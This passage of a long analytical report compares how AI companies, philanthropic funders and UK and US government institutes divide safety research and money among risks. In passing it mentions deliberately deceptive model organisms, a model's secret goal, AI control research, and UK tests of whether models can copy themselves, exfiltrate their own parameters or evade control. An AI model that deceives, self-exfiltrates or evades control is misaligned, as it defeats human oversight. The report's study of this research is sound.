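Company papers focused mostly on alignment and testing, and both topics grew quickly. Companies became less interested in bias, leaving the topic to universities. The field as a whole kept studying bias, and *Whose Safety?* found that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers at conferences from 2020 to 2025.

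Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight kinds of real-world risk. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The last column below shows the ratio of university papers to company papers. The ratio for all generative AI research is 2.3, so a higher ratio means that companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to the subject than universities did.

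| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| *All generative AI* | *3,578* | *1,527* | *2.3* |

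Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect harms that arise after deployment. But the universities' share is also low, at 6%, and both figures are shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with harm. The search would also miss a paper on emotional dependence that never used a word like "addictive". Still, it found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.AI over teenagers who had harmed themselves.

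The category totals somewhat overstate the neglect of risks after deployment, because the language model classified several papers on sycophancy and persuasion as alignment, although the definitions put those topics under risks after deployment. The company totals also mostly reflect Google DeepMind, which wrote 969 of the 1,527 company papers on generative AI. OpenAI wrote 64 and Anthropic 62.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Stanford University (2025) reported that the whole industry was still opaque about how people use its models and how those models affect society.

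### Counts that reach 2026

The Future of Life Institute has the most recent count of safety papers by company. It covers papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, and leaves out work on hallucination.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
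| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alibaba had four papers over the whole period, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none. The institute did not sort the papers by topic, but it published the list, so someone could sort all 127 into Delaney and colleagues' categories and find out which of the gaps have closed.

These figures depend heavily on one person's judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled the papers up to July 2025, and the institute added the rest. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, an early version, he called the spreadsheet unreliable and said he had been pickier than Delaney and colleagues.

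Even the ranking of the companies changes with the source. At the three conferences, DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Anthropic leads the institute's list but comes last in this count, probably because it publishes so much of its research on its own website. OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues used, contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those separately.

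A third count measures the share of each company's published research that is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, running to the end of 2025. A language model estimated from the title alone whether each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, though the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly overlap.

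The fall in safety's share of Anthropic's output seems to conflict with the institute's table, in which the company's safety papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Both could be true if Anthropic's other posts grew faster. A simpler explanation is that *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* did not cover Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many safety posts. A reader pointed this out in the comments, and Finke agreed to add the blog to a second version.

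Titles are a weak guide for OpenAI too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) compared 424 of OpenAI's web articles with 180 of its publications and found that the articles grouped very different concerns under "AI safety", while the publications kept them more distinct. Running a model on blog post titles therefore partly measures how OpenAI presents its work to the public.

### Do incentives predict the topics?

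Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have three incentives to do safety research. It can improve their reputation with customers and recruits, help them comply with regulation, and make their products more useful.

Training a chatbot on human feedback helps a company protect its reputation, reduce its legal and regulatory risk, and make its product more useful. The chatbot becomes less likely to insult a customer or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at doing what people ask. Research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to have a flaw such as deceptiveness, has none of these benefits. It may alarm the public, encourage new rules, and provide evidence of negligence if someone later sues the company.

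The counts fit the argument at both ends of the table, with 31 papers for human feedback and one for model organisms, but they fit less well in the middle. Honest AI would be very valuable to customers, yet it had only three papers. Interpretability had 19, although few customers would notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the interpretability count better than incentives do.

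The same team judged the incentives and counted the papers, so even a good fit between the two is weak evidence. Strauss and colleagues' keyword figures are a somewhat better test because they divide the subject differently. Companies published relatively more than universities on hallucination and coding errors, which make a product worse for paying customers, and relatively little on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Commercial usefulness predicts both results, but not the shortage of papers on medicine and finance, where companies could expect plenty of customers. In medicine, the shortage may simply reflect that universities have medical schools and find it easier to study hospitals.

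Bias is a harder case for the theory. A biased product hurts a company's reputation and can break the law, so companies have good reason to study bias. But a published finding of bias could help a plaintiff or a competitor. A count of papers reflects both the incentive to do research and the incentive to publish it, which can conflict.

The argument can also support opposite predictions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* noted that if researchers struggled to create model organisms, this would suggest that alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for regulation. That possibility might give companies a reason to fund the work. The reader also asked why control wasn't on the list of topics needing outside help, given that it had no papers and companies had little obvious incentive to pursue it.

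Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to ideology, particularly a belief among company researchers that AI could cause human extinction. If that belief had decided the topics, there would probably be many papers on power-seeking, control and model organisms, but by July 2024 those three topics had four papers in total. Interpretability is more ambiguous, because it could appeal both to people worried about deceptive AI and to people trying to build a better product.

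Feasibility also affects which topics companies publish on. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of what it called "pragmatic interpretability". The team attributed the change to what had worked rather than to a new estimate of the danger, explaining that incomplete understanding of models had already produced useful results, such as getting a model to reveal a secret goal.

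### How publication rules can look like new priorities

A company can change what it publishes without changing what it studies. If it carries out $W_i$ projects on topic $i$ and publishes a fraction $p_i$ of them, the topic's share of its papers is

$$\frac{p_i W_i}{\sum_j p_j W_j}$$

A topic's share of a company's published papers can fall even if the company does as much research on it as before. Suppose a company does 20 projects on interpretability and 20 on robustness every year and publishes them all. If it holds back 15 of the robustness papers the next year, robustness falls from half of its papers to a fifth. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished because it could teach attackers how to get past a company's defences, so companies may neglect it even less than its ten papers suggest.

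Safety's share of all papers also depends on how many capability papers companies publish. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If DeepMind withholds more capability papers than safety papers, safety's share rises even when the amount of safety research stays the same, which could explain the slight rise Finke found.

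An embargo also lowers the yearly paper count only temporarily, while a ban would keep it low. If a topic produces 20 papers a year at a steady rate, a new six-month delay cuts the first year's total to ten, and the count returns to 20 the year after. DeepMind's nine safety papers in 2025, followed by seven in the first five months of 2026, fit a delay slightly better than a ban. But the numbers are small, the list's maintainer changed in mid-2025, and the embargo may have covered few safety papers.

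Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the company may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no AI products to protect, also published less in 2024. The database may have been missing some recent papers, in which case only the part of DeepMind's decline that exceeds the universities' needs another explanation.

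Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research stays private. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who say that companies have left some of it unpublished, partly out of concern for public relations, or delayed it with long embargoes. Other reasons are more ordinary, such as the time it takes to write a paper. One of Finke's readers argued that companies rarely share research that improves their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. If so, public papers overstate safety's share of these companies' research, and the published safety work leans towards topics that help the product.

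Publication rules can also affect where researchers work. Fortune reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. When a safety researcher continues the same project at another company, the work moves from one company's count to the other's without changing the amount of research. Adding the companies' counts together removes this effect. In the Future of Life Institute's list, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had 22 safety papers between them in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

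## Which risks did philanthropic money go to?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied about 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient sorts its AI grants by type of work, such as research or training, and most other funders also use categories that don't match any list of risks. This makes it much harder to find out which risks the money was meant to address than how much was given.

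### One dominant funder

The best comparison of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund public project proposals. Manifund warns that many of the bulletin's figures are guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
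| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| *Sum* | *566* | *1,852* |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The other funders' combined giving grows more than fivefold, although this growth is slightly overstated because the 2025 figure for Astralis is missing.

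The table counts some money twice. Coefficient promised $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the four smaller funders. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to change the overall pattern. But separate rows can also share a donor. Moskovitz is putting $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so the field depends on fewer donors than it appears to in the table.

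Missing grants are a bigger problem. Coefficient's public database leaves out a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026, another of more than $70 million and a third of $10 million. Together they are worth about as much as the $241 million the database lists for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2026. The listed totals for past years also change. The $409 million for 2025 includes a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, whose listed total for that year fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

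Manifund also runs Trace, a much larger database of grants. *Announcing Trace* put its coverage at $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026, and by November it had grown to $3.5 billion. Trace can break funding down by cause, but Manifund (2026) cautions that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong. Trace also fills gaps with estimates. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, itemised grants make up only 9% of the estimated $47 million. Trace therefore can't reliably detect a shift of a few percentage points between risks.

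### AI and biosecurity grew together

Coefficient Giving's own statements provide a more consistent series of figures. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work gave the sums committed in each area. "Fieldbuilding" means training, events and other support for people entering the field.

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Ratio |
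|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected by December | over $150 million by September | unclear |

Funding for AI and biosecurity each roughly doubled in 2025, so the ratio between them barely changed. AI received 85% of their combined total in 2024 and 84% in 2025. The 2026 figures cover different periods, because biosecurity commitments are counted only to early September. If those commitments continued at the same pace for the rest of the year, the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would be about 4.6. If they stopped, it would be about 6.7. The ratio may therefore have risen or fallen in 2026.

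If new evidence had convinced Coefficient that AI had become more dangerous relative to pandemics, AI's share of its spending on the two should have grown. It didn't in 2025, which suggests a larger budget for both. However, someone might use AI to help design a pathogen, so expecting powerful AI sooner is also a reason to spend more on biosecurity. Coefficient also describes staff time as its main constraint, so the ratio could have stayed steady by accident if the two teams hired at a similar rate.

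Coefficient Giving's total giving, which includes global health and farm animal welfare, rose by over 50% to more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). As a share of total giving, AI commitments went from about a quarter to about a third, an increase that a comparison with biosecurity alone would miss.

### What the AI grants paid for

Coefficient does not publish a split between misuse and misalignment, but it gives figures for technical safety research. Subtracting these from the AI totals gives a rough breakdown by type of work.

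| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4-fold |
| Other AI work, including security and fieldbuilding | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6-fold |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1-fold |

Technical research rose from 27% to 45% of the total, assuming Coefficient used the same definitions in both documents. This split changed much more than the split between AI and biosecurity.

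Much of the technical money followed a call for proposals in early 2025. The $40 million call covered 21 research areas, from interpretability to tests of dangerous capabilities, according to *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)*, which Klein (2026) wrote for Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. These areas concern more than one risk. Interpretability may help reveal that a model has hidden aims, while a test of whether a model can help build a weapon is mainly about misuse. Klein also put Coefficient's annual spending on AI safety at $46–50 million, which fits its technical grants in 2024 but is far below its total for 2024 or 2025.

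The public list isn't enough to determine which risks philanthropic money went to. It includes 189 grants for 2025 in the main AI fund, but the CEO's letter reports more than 200 for technical safety alone.

For 2026, the clearest evidence is four grants that Coefficient Giving chose to describe:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research and Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.
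- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures the progress of AI and does not specialise in any one risk.
- An initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The Resolution and Redwood grants total more than $230 million, nearly a quarter of the billion dollars expected for 2026, and both are mainly about misalignment. Redwood's grant also shows that paper counts can be a poor guide to funding, since very few conference papers are about control. But the funder chose to highlight these two grants, so they may not be typical of its grants overall. The commitments also cover different periods, so part of the 2026 total will pay for work in later years.

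### Why Coefficient gave more

In the CEO's letter, Coefficient's Alexander Berger attributed the 2025 rise in technical grants mainly to feasibility. He wrote that in early 2025 his colleagues saw that better AI was making safety experiments more tractable. By his account, the field was now limited more by funding and talent than by a lack of useful research directions. Coefficient responded with the call for proposals and a simpler approval process.

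By September 2026 the main reason was shorter timelines, meaning earlier estimates of when AI will transform the world. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that their own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, its growing ability to program independently, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience of using AI. Shorter timelines make both misuse and misalignment more urgent, so they could justify a larger budget without favouring work on either risk.

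The timing supports feasibility as the better explanation for 2025. Berger wrote in March 2026 that the leadership had been paying more attention to short timelines "in recent months", and most of the technical grants had gone out before then. But Coefficient had already begun preparing for short timelines in early 2025, so concern about them may have played some part.

Coefficient's second reason, given in September, was that a wave of new philanthropy may be coming and it wants organisations to be large enough to use it. Because hiring takes time, it considers money today more valuable to them than money in two years. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the potential new money at $40 billion a year and links it to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Preparing for that money makes sense even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

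In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By September, Coefficient expected it to almost triple, and in August it had committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. There are several possible explanations for the change. Estimates of AI progress may have shifted further. Coefficient had also reorganised its approvals that spring, so that a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved the mathematics grant 12 days after the first conversation.

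Coefficient's own post is good evidence of how much it promised but weaker evidence of its motives, particularly since the post also advertises jobs and invites people to start new organisations. Coefficient gave no estimates of risk from before and after the change, and it did not say what it would have funded if timelines had stayed the same. Dated internal estimates would be more convincing. So would a list of rejected proposals, which would show whether its standards had changed or it had received better applications.

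The name change is unlikely to have caused the growth in 2025. Coefficient adopted the new name in November, after most of that growth had happened, and chose it to reflect its work with more donors rather than a new view of AI.

### Freedom, fairness and a second donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller but publishes more about how it divides its money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been its main donor. In each round, about a dozen *recommenders* assess the applications and draw a curve for each application showing how much good they think additional money would do. The donor decides how far to trust each recommender, and software combines the curves into proposed grants.

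In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants. By recipients' main work, about 86% of this was for AI, 7% for biosecurity, and the rest for causes such as longevity and forecasting. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a combined $2.25 million for two biosecurity groups, SecureBio and SecureDNA, up from $0.38 million in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Their share of the money more than tripled, but most of the increase came from one grant to SecureDNA, which is too little to establish a trend.

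The fund has also run an unusually explicit experiment in framing. In 2024 it added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its Main Track, each with its own recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that a bipartisan panel may neglect values that the political left or right tends to champion. The Freedom Track presents AI as a possible source of concentrated authority, and the Fairness Track focuses on how AI could help people with little power.

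| Recommended by ($ million) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 14.97 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 13.99 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 1.80 | 8.02 |
| Average of all recommenders | 1.69 | 3.58 | 10.40 |
| Total | 19.01 | 34.33 | 63.13 |
| *Freedom Track's share* | *17%* | *41%* | *49%* |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track to give $2–4 million in 2026, but the total was nearly eight times the top of that range. The fund's rounds usually exceed their estimates, and according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every completed round from late 2022 to 2024 did. The Freedom Track still stands out because the 2026 round as a whole was only a little over twice the top of its range.

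Part of the explanation is that Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in 2026. Manifund calls the 2026 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first with more than one donor, but the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists three donors to a small round on AI hardware. Tallinn gave $34.1 million in the 2026 round, almost exactly what he gave in the 2025 round, and Moskovitz gave $29.0 million, which accounts for nearly all the growth in the total.

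The Freedom Track's recommendations rose by $17.2 million. The larger total would have raised them by $11.7 million if the track had kept its 2025 share, so the extra money explains about two-thirds of the increase. It cannot explain why the track's share rose from 17% to 41% the year before, when Tallinn was the only donor.

The freedom label doesn't explain that earlier jump well either. Applicants in 2025 could mark their projects as relevant to freedom, fairness or both. Projects marked only for freedom received $1.11 million from all recommenders together, and those marked for both received $10.71 million. Since Freedom recommenders gave $13.99 million, at least $2.17 million of their money must have gone to projects not marked for freedom. For example, they gave $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been a centre of research on misalignment. The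 fund acknowledged that recommenders had funded projects outside their own tracks so often that the distinctions between tracks had become less meaningful.

The track totals mostly show whose advice the donors took. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the 2026 recommenders, explains that donors set the budget and divide it among recommenders only at the end. The same two people were the publicly named Freedom recommenders in 2024 and 2025. Tallinn may have come to trust them more, or they may have found more projects he wanted to fund.

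Framing could still have had an indirect effect, because the fund chose those recommenders for their commitment to freedom. Measuring that effect would require comparing their choices with those of similar people recruited without the label. Without that comparison, the Freedom Track's ninefold growth in two years is poor evidence of a similar rise in donors' interest in threats to freedom.

How applicants talked about AI affected their chances of funding more directly. In 2026 the company that runs the fund said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The fund later withdrew one recommendation because of a researcher's public statements.

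Its three themed rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, pose a different problem for anyone counting AI grants. The fund linked each theme to AI, arguing for instance that the way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat sentient beings. But in the climate and animal rounds, it also accepted projects unrelated to AI. A keyword search of the announcements would count them all as AI funding.

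### Funders who name the problem differently

Other funders' risk categories are harder to compare with Coefficient's. These funders include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and Founders Pledge, which runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks.

| Funder | What it calls the problem | What it is known to pay for |
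|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience" in biology and cyber security, model safety, effects on young people | No published list of resilience grants by 1 November 2026 |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and national security | Nine organisations and a civics programme |
| Macroscopic | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Among other things, research on the role of middle powers |
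| Founders Pledge | Cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of human oversight | Tests for manipulation, comparable test results, policy coordination and communications |

**The OpenAI Foundation** groups together harms that other funders separate: biological and cyber attacks, which are forms of misuse; model safety, which includes misalignment; and effects on young people, which concern how users and chatbots interact. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but without a list of recipients, outsiders can't tell how it divided the money. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

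For a different programme, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help with community services, the arts and journalism. Most of these grants are not for reducing a risk, so counting them as AI safety funding would inflate the field's total. Leaving out the resilience grants because the foundation has not published a list of their recipients would understate it.

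**Humanity AI** has promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Its headings largely concern AI's effects on institutions and livelihoods, which this report would class as structural risk. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*, also written for Granted, describes $500,000 for each of nine organisations and $3 million for a civics programme, a total of $7.5 million. Granted's *Humanity AI's First $18M* reports that the coalition has also promised a $10 million open call, which would account for most of the remainder. If so, more than half of the "first $18 million" had no recipients when the coalition announced it.

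Manifund's table does not include Humanity AI. If the coalition kept to its schedule, it would add $100 million a year, raising the 2026 sum by only about 5%, and structural risk would still receive little of the philanthropic money. That comparison depends on which grants are counted. According to Klein, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $75.8 million in 2025 to groups that use AI for purposes such as health and crisis response. This was more than Longview gave for AI safety, but it mainly funded beneficial uses of AI rather than the study of its dangers.

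The Packard Foundation, a member of the coalition, funded the same project under different headings in 2025 and 2026. Both grants supported the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to discuss AI risks. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second, which was half as large, under a heading for democracy, rights and governance. A tally by heading would therefore count the $150,000 granted in 2026 as new spending on democracy, even though it continued the foundation's support for the dialogues.

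Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also changed the name of its "AI Safety Science" programme to "Science of Trustworthy AI". Two of its other 2026 calls were on interpretability and multi-agent safety, both familiar safety topics, so the foundation had not left the field. It had not announced any recipients from its 2026 calls by November, so it is too early to compare the projects it chose under each name.

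**Macroscopic** names misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems as its AI priorities. It is also collaborating on a call for proposals worth about $10 million, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). The call seeks work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, for instance by evaluating models or checking compliance with international agreements. Such work could equally reduce the risk of misuse, misalignment or an arms race. The $100 million in Manifund's table probably overstates Macroscopic's AI spending as well, because Macroscopic gave that figure as a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare.

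**Founders Pledge** shows the widest gap between the dangers it stresses and the projects it funds. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) opens with an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks, then warns of biological weapons and AI that escapes human oversight. None of its five grants is specifically for cyber security or biological weapons:

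- $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people.
- $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests.
- $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a dashboard that makes test results comparable.
- $301,600 to Future Matters for coordination among about 130 organisations.
- $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and communications in Britain.

Manipulation tests received 60% of the $1.16 million. Founders Pledge argues that governments are already responding to the cyber danger, while Google is the only major developer whose safety framework formally tracks manipulation. A small funder can reasonably use the best-known danger to explain why AI matters while funding something that others neglect. But classifying these grants by the opening paragraphs would put them under the wrong risks.

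The last grant on the list pays directly for persuasion. Founders Pledge believes political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened, and wants the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to defend it through polling, press coverage and coordinated messages. The Future of Life Institute similarly funds online creators and, Manifund reports, prioritizes content about loss of control and AI replacing people. Philanthropists can therefore influence a risk's prominence as well as respond to it. If public concern rises after such grants and more funding follows, the concern will not be an independent cause of the funding.

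## Did government AI institutes change their spending when their names changed?

Government institutes are a cleaner test of framing than foundations, because governments renamed them on known dates. The British institute's funding has grown since February 2025, when the government replaced "safety" in its name with "security", but the clearest increase came 20 months later. The American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, and Congress allowed the institute up to about $10 million a year both before and after. Both institutes continued their earlier work on cyber attacks and biological weapons. The British institute also added research on crime, and the American one added tests of Chinese models.

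### The British institute's budget and staff

The British body began as a taskforce and has since changed its name, its prime minister and its department.

| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on advanced AI models | £100 million |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | A promise to keep yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level |
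| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Nothing new |
| June 2025 | Spending review | £240 million |
| July 2026 | The institute moves to the Cabinet Office | Nothing new |
| October 2026 | Budget package | £120 million more |

These are all commitments, and most came without a timetable, so they are hard to compare. The £240 million reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons is more than double the £100 million, but it may not mean higher annual funding. The government's research settlement in that review runs for four years, which would make it £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million per financial year that the AI Security Institute gives as its funding. Over three years, it would be £80 million a year, about a fifth more.

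The original £100 million is just as hard to turn into a yearly figure. If it covered the two financial years before the renaming, the institute had £50 million a year, and £66 million would be a rise of about a third. That split is a guess, and with a different one there might be no rise.

The £240 million came four months after the renaming, but that timing doesn't show that the new name affected funding either. A spending review sets budgets across the whole government, so the institute would have needed a new settlement that summer whatever its name was.

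The £120 million is the first sum that clearly adds to an earlier plan. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers described it as additional investment but again gave no period. If it covers the same years as the £240 million, the annual amount rises by half.

Staff numbers are even less informative, because the sources all give a round figure of about 100. DSIT (2026), then the institute's parent department, reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the AI minister also said it had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives roughly 100 employees in total, which can't be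 right if the institute has policy and operations teams as well as 100 technical staff. The institute could have grown by a fifth over the year without any of these figures showing it.

Headcount would be a poor guide to the budget anyway. According to The Star, staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000. A hundred people on that maximum would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and employer taxes, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover other spending, including other staff, grants and testing. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it doesn't have to pay for from its budget. A small team that runs large experiments could use far more resources than a larger team that interviews experts.

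In July 2026 the institute changed departments but kept its name. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, split up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the responsibilities moving to the centre of government. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the House of Lords it would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The extra £120 million came three months later.

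The clearest new money arrived soon after the institute moved closer to the prime minister, and long after its name changed from "safety" to "security". One case isn't enough to establish that the move caused the funding, since a prime minister who cares about AI would be likely both to move the institute and to fund it. The move also makes the next accounts harder to use, because the institute's spending for 2026–27 may be split between two departments.

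### What the institute worked on before and after

In early 2024 the institute described its tests under four headings: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and safeguards (protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the name change, lists six risk domains and several kinds of general research. Most of the old headings clearly correspond to parts of the new agenda.

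| Before the renaming | After the renaming | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber attack | Cyber misuse | Continued |
| Misuse: chemistry and biology | Dual-use science | Continued |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, including alignment and control | Continued |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence | Continued under new headings |
| Safeguards | Safeguards | Continued |
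| No separate team | Criminal misuse | Added in February 2025 |
| Bias, part of the launch remit | No heading | Dropped from the remit |

The amount of finished work in each domain supports this reading, since teams don't usually build this much in a few months. For cyber misuse, the institute had already built more than 80 automated tests and a method for security experts to probe a model by hand. For autonomous systems, it had 50 tasks on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, including one that checks whether a model can smuggle out its own parameters while doing a legitimate job.

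The criminal misuse team had produced much less. It had put together a set of questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and a language model graded the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or refused. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text, allowed only one attempt per question and measured only whether the tested model complied. They didn't measure whether the answers would help a criminal more than an internet search would, which the team planned to study next.

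Adding this team increased the stated emphasis on misuse, from two of five risk domains (cyber and dual-use science) to three of six. The institute's budget and staff totals don't separate the teams, so they don't show what share of money or staff goes to misuse. The amount of text on each domain in the agenda doesn't indicate the domain's size either. For example, the agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science.

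The institute continued its work on misalignment after its name changed, although the new name fits that work rather badly. Its autonomous systems team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them and whether they are inclined to try. The institute's website lists alignment and control as separate research areas. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in March that research on AI evading human control was continuing and that the institute was also supporting outside researchers working on alignment.

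Societal resilience covers the risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society. That is close to structural risk, and it isn't what most people mean by security either. Anyone who classified the institute by its current name would miss this work, and the old name might have hidden how much it was already doing on cyber attack and weapons.

Bias is the only topic that was clearly dropped from the remit, and it is unclear how much work ended as a result. The 2024 list had no separate heading for bias, though tests of societal impacts could have included some work on it. Project names and staff hours from before February 2025 would show how much there was.

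### How ministers explained the new name

Kyle's claim that the name matched what the team had "always focussed on" is well supported for cyber attack and for chemical and biological weapons, but less so for crime, because he created the criminal misuse team when he announced the name.

His department also presented the change at first as a new direction, not a continuation. It did so at a security conference in Munich on the day of the renaming. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a post published that day by ADS Group, a trade body for aerospace, defence and security companies, described a "revitalised" institute. It reported that protecting national security and citizens from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the same two aims would "continue to be" a driving principle.

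Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee on the same day as his statement. He wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body, which is an argument about framing. He also made a claim about risk, that AI abilities relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months.

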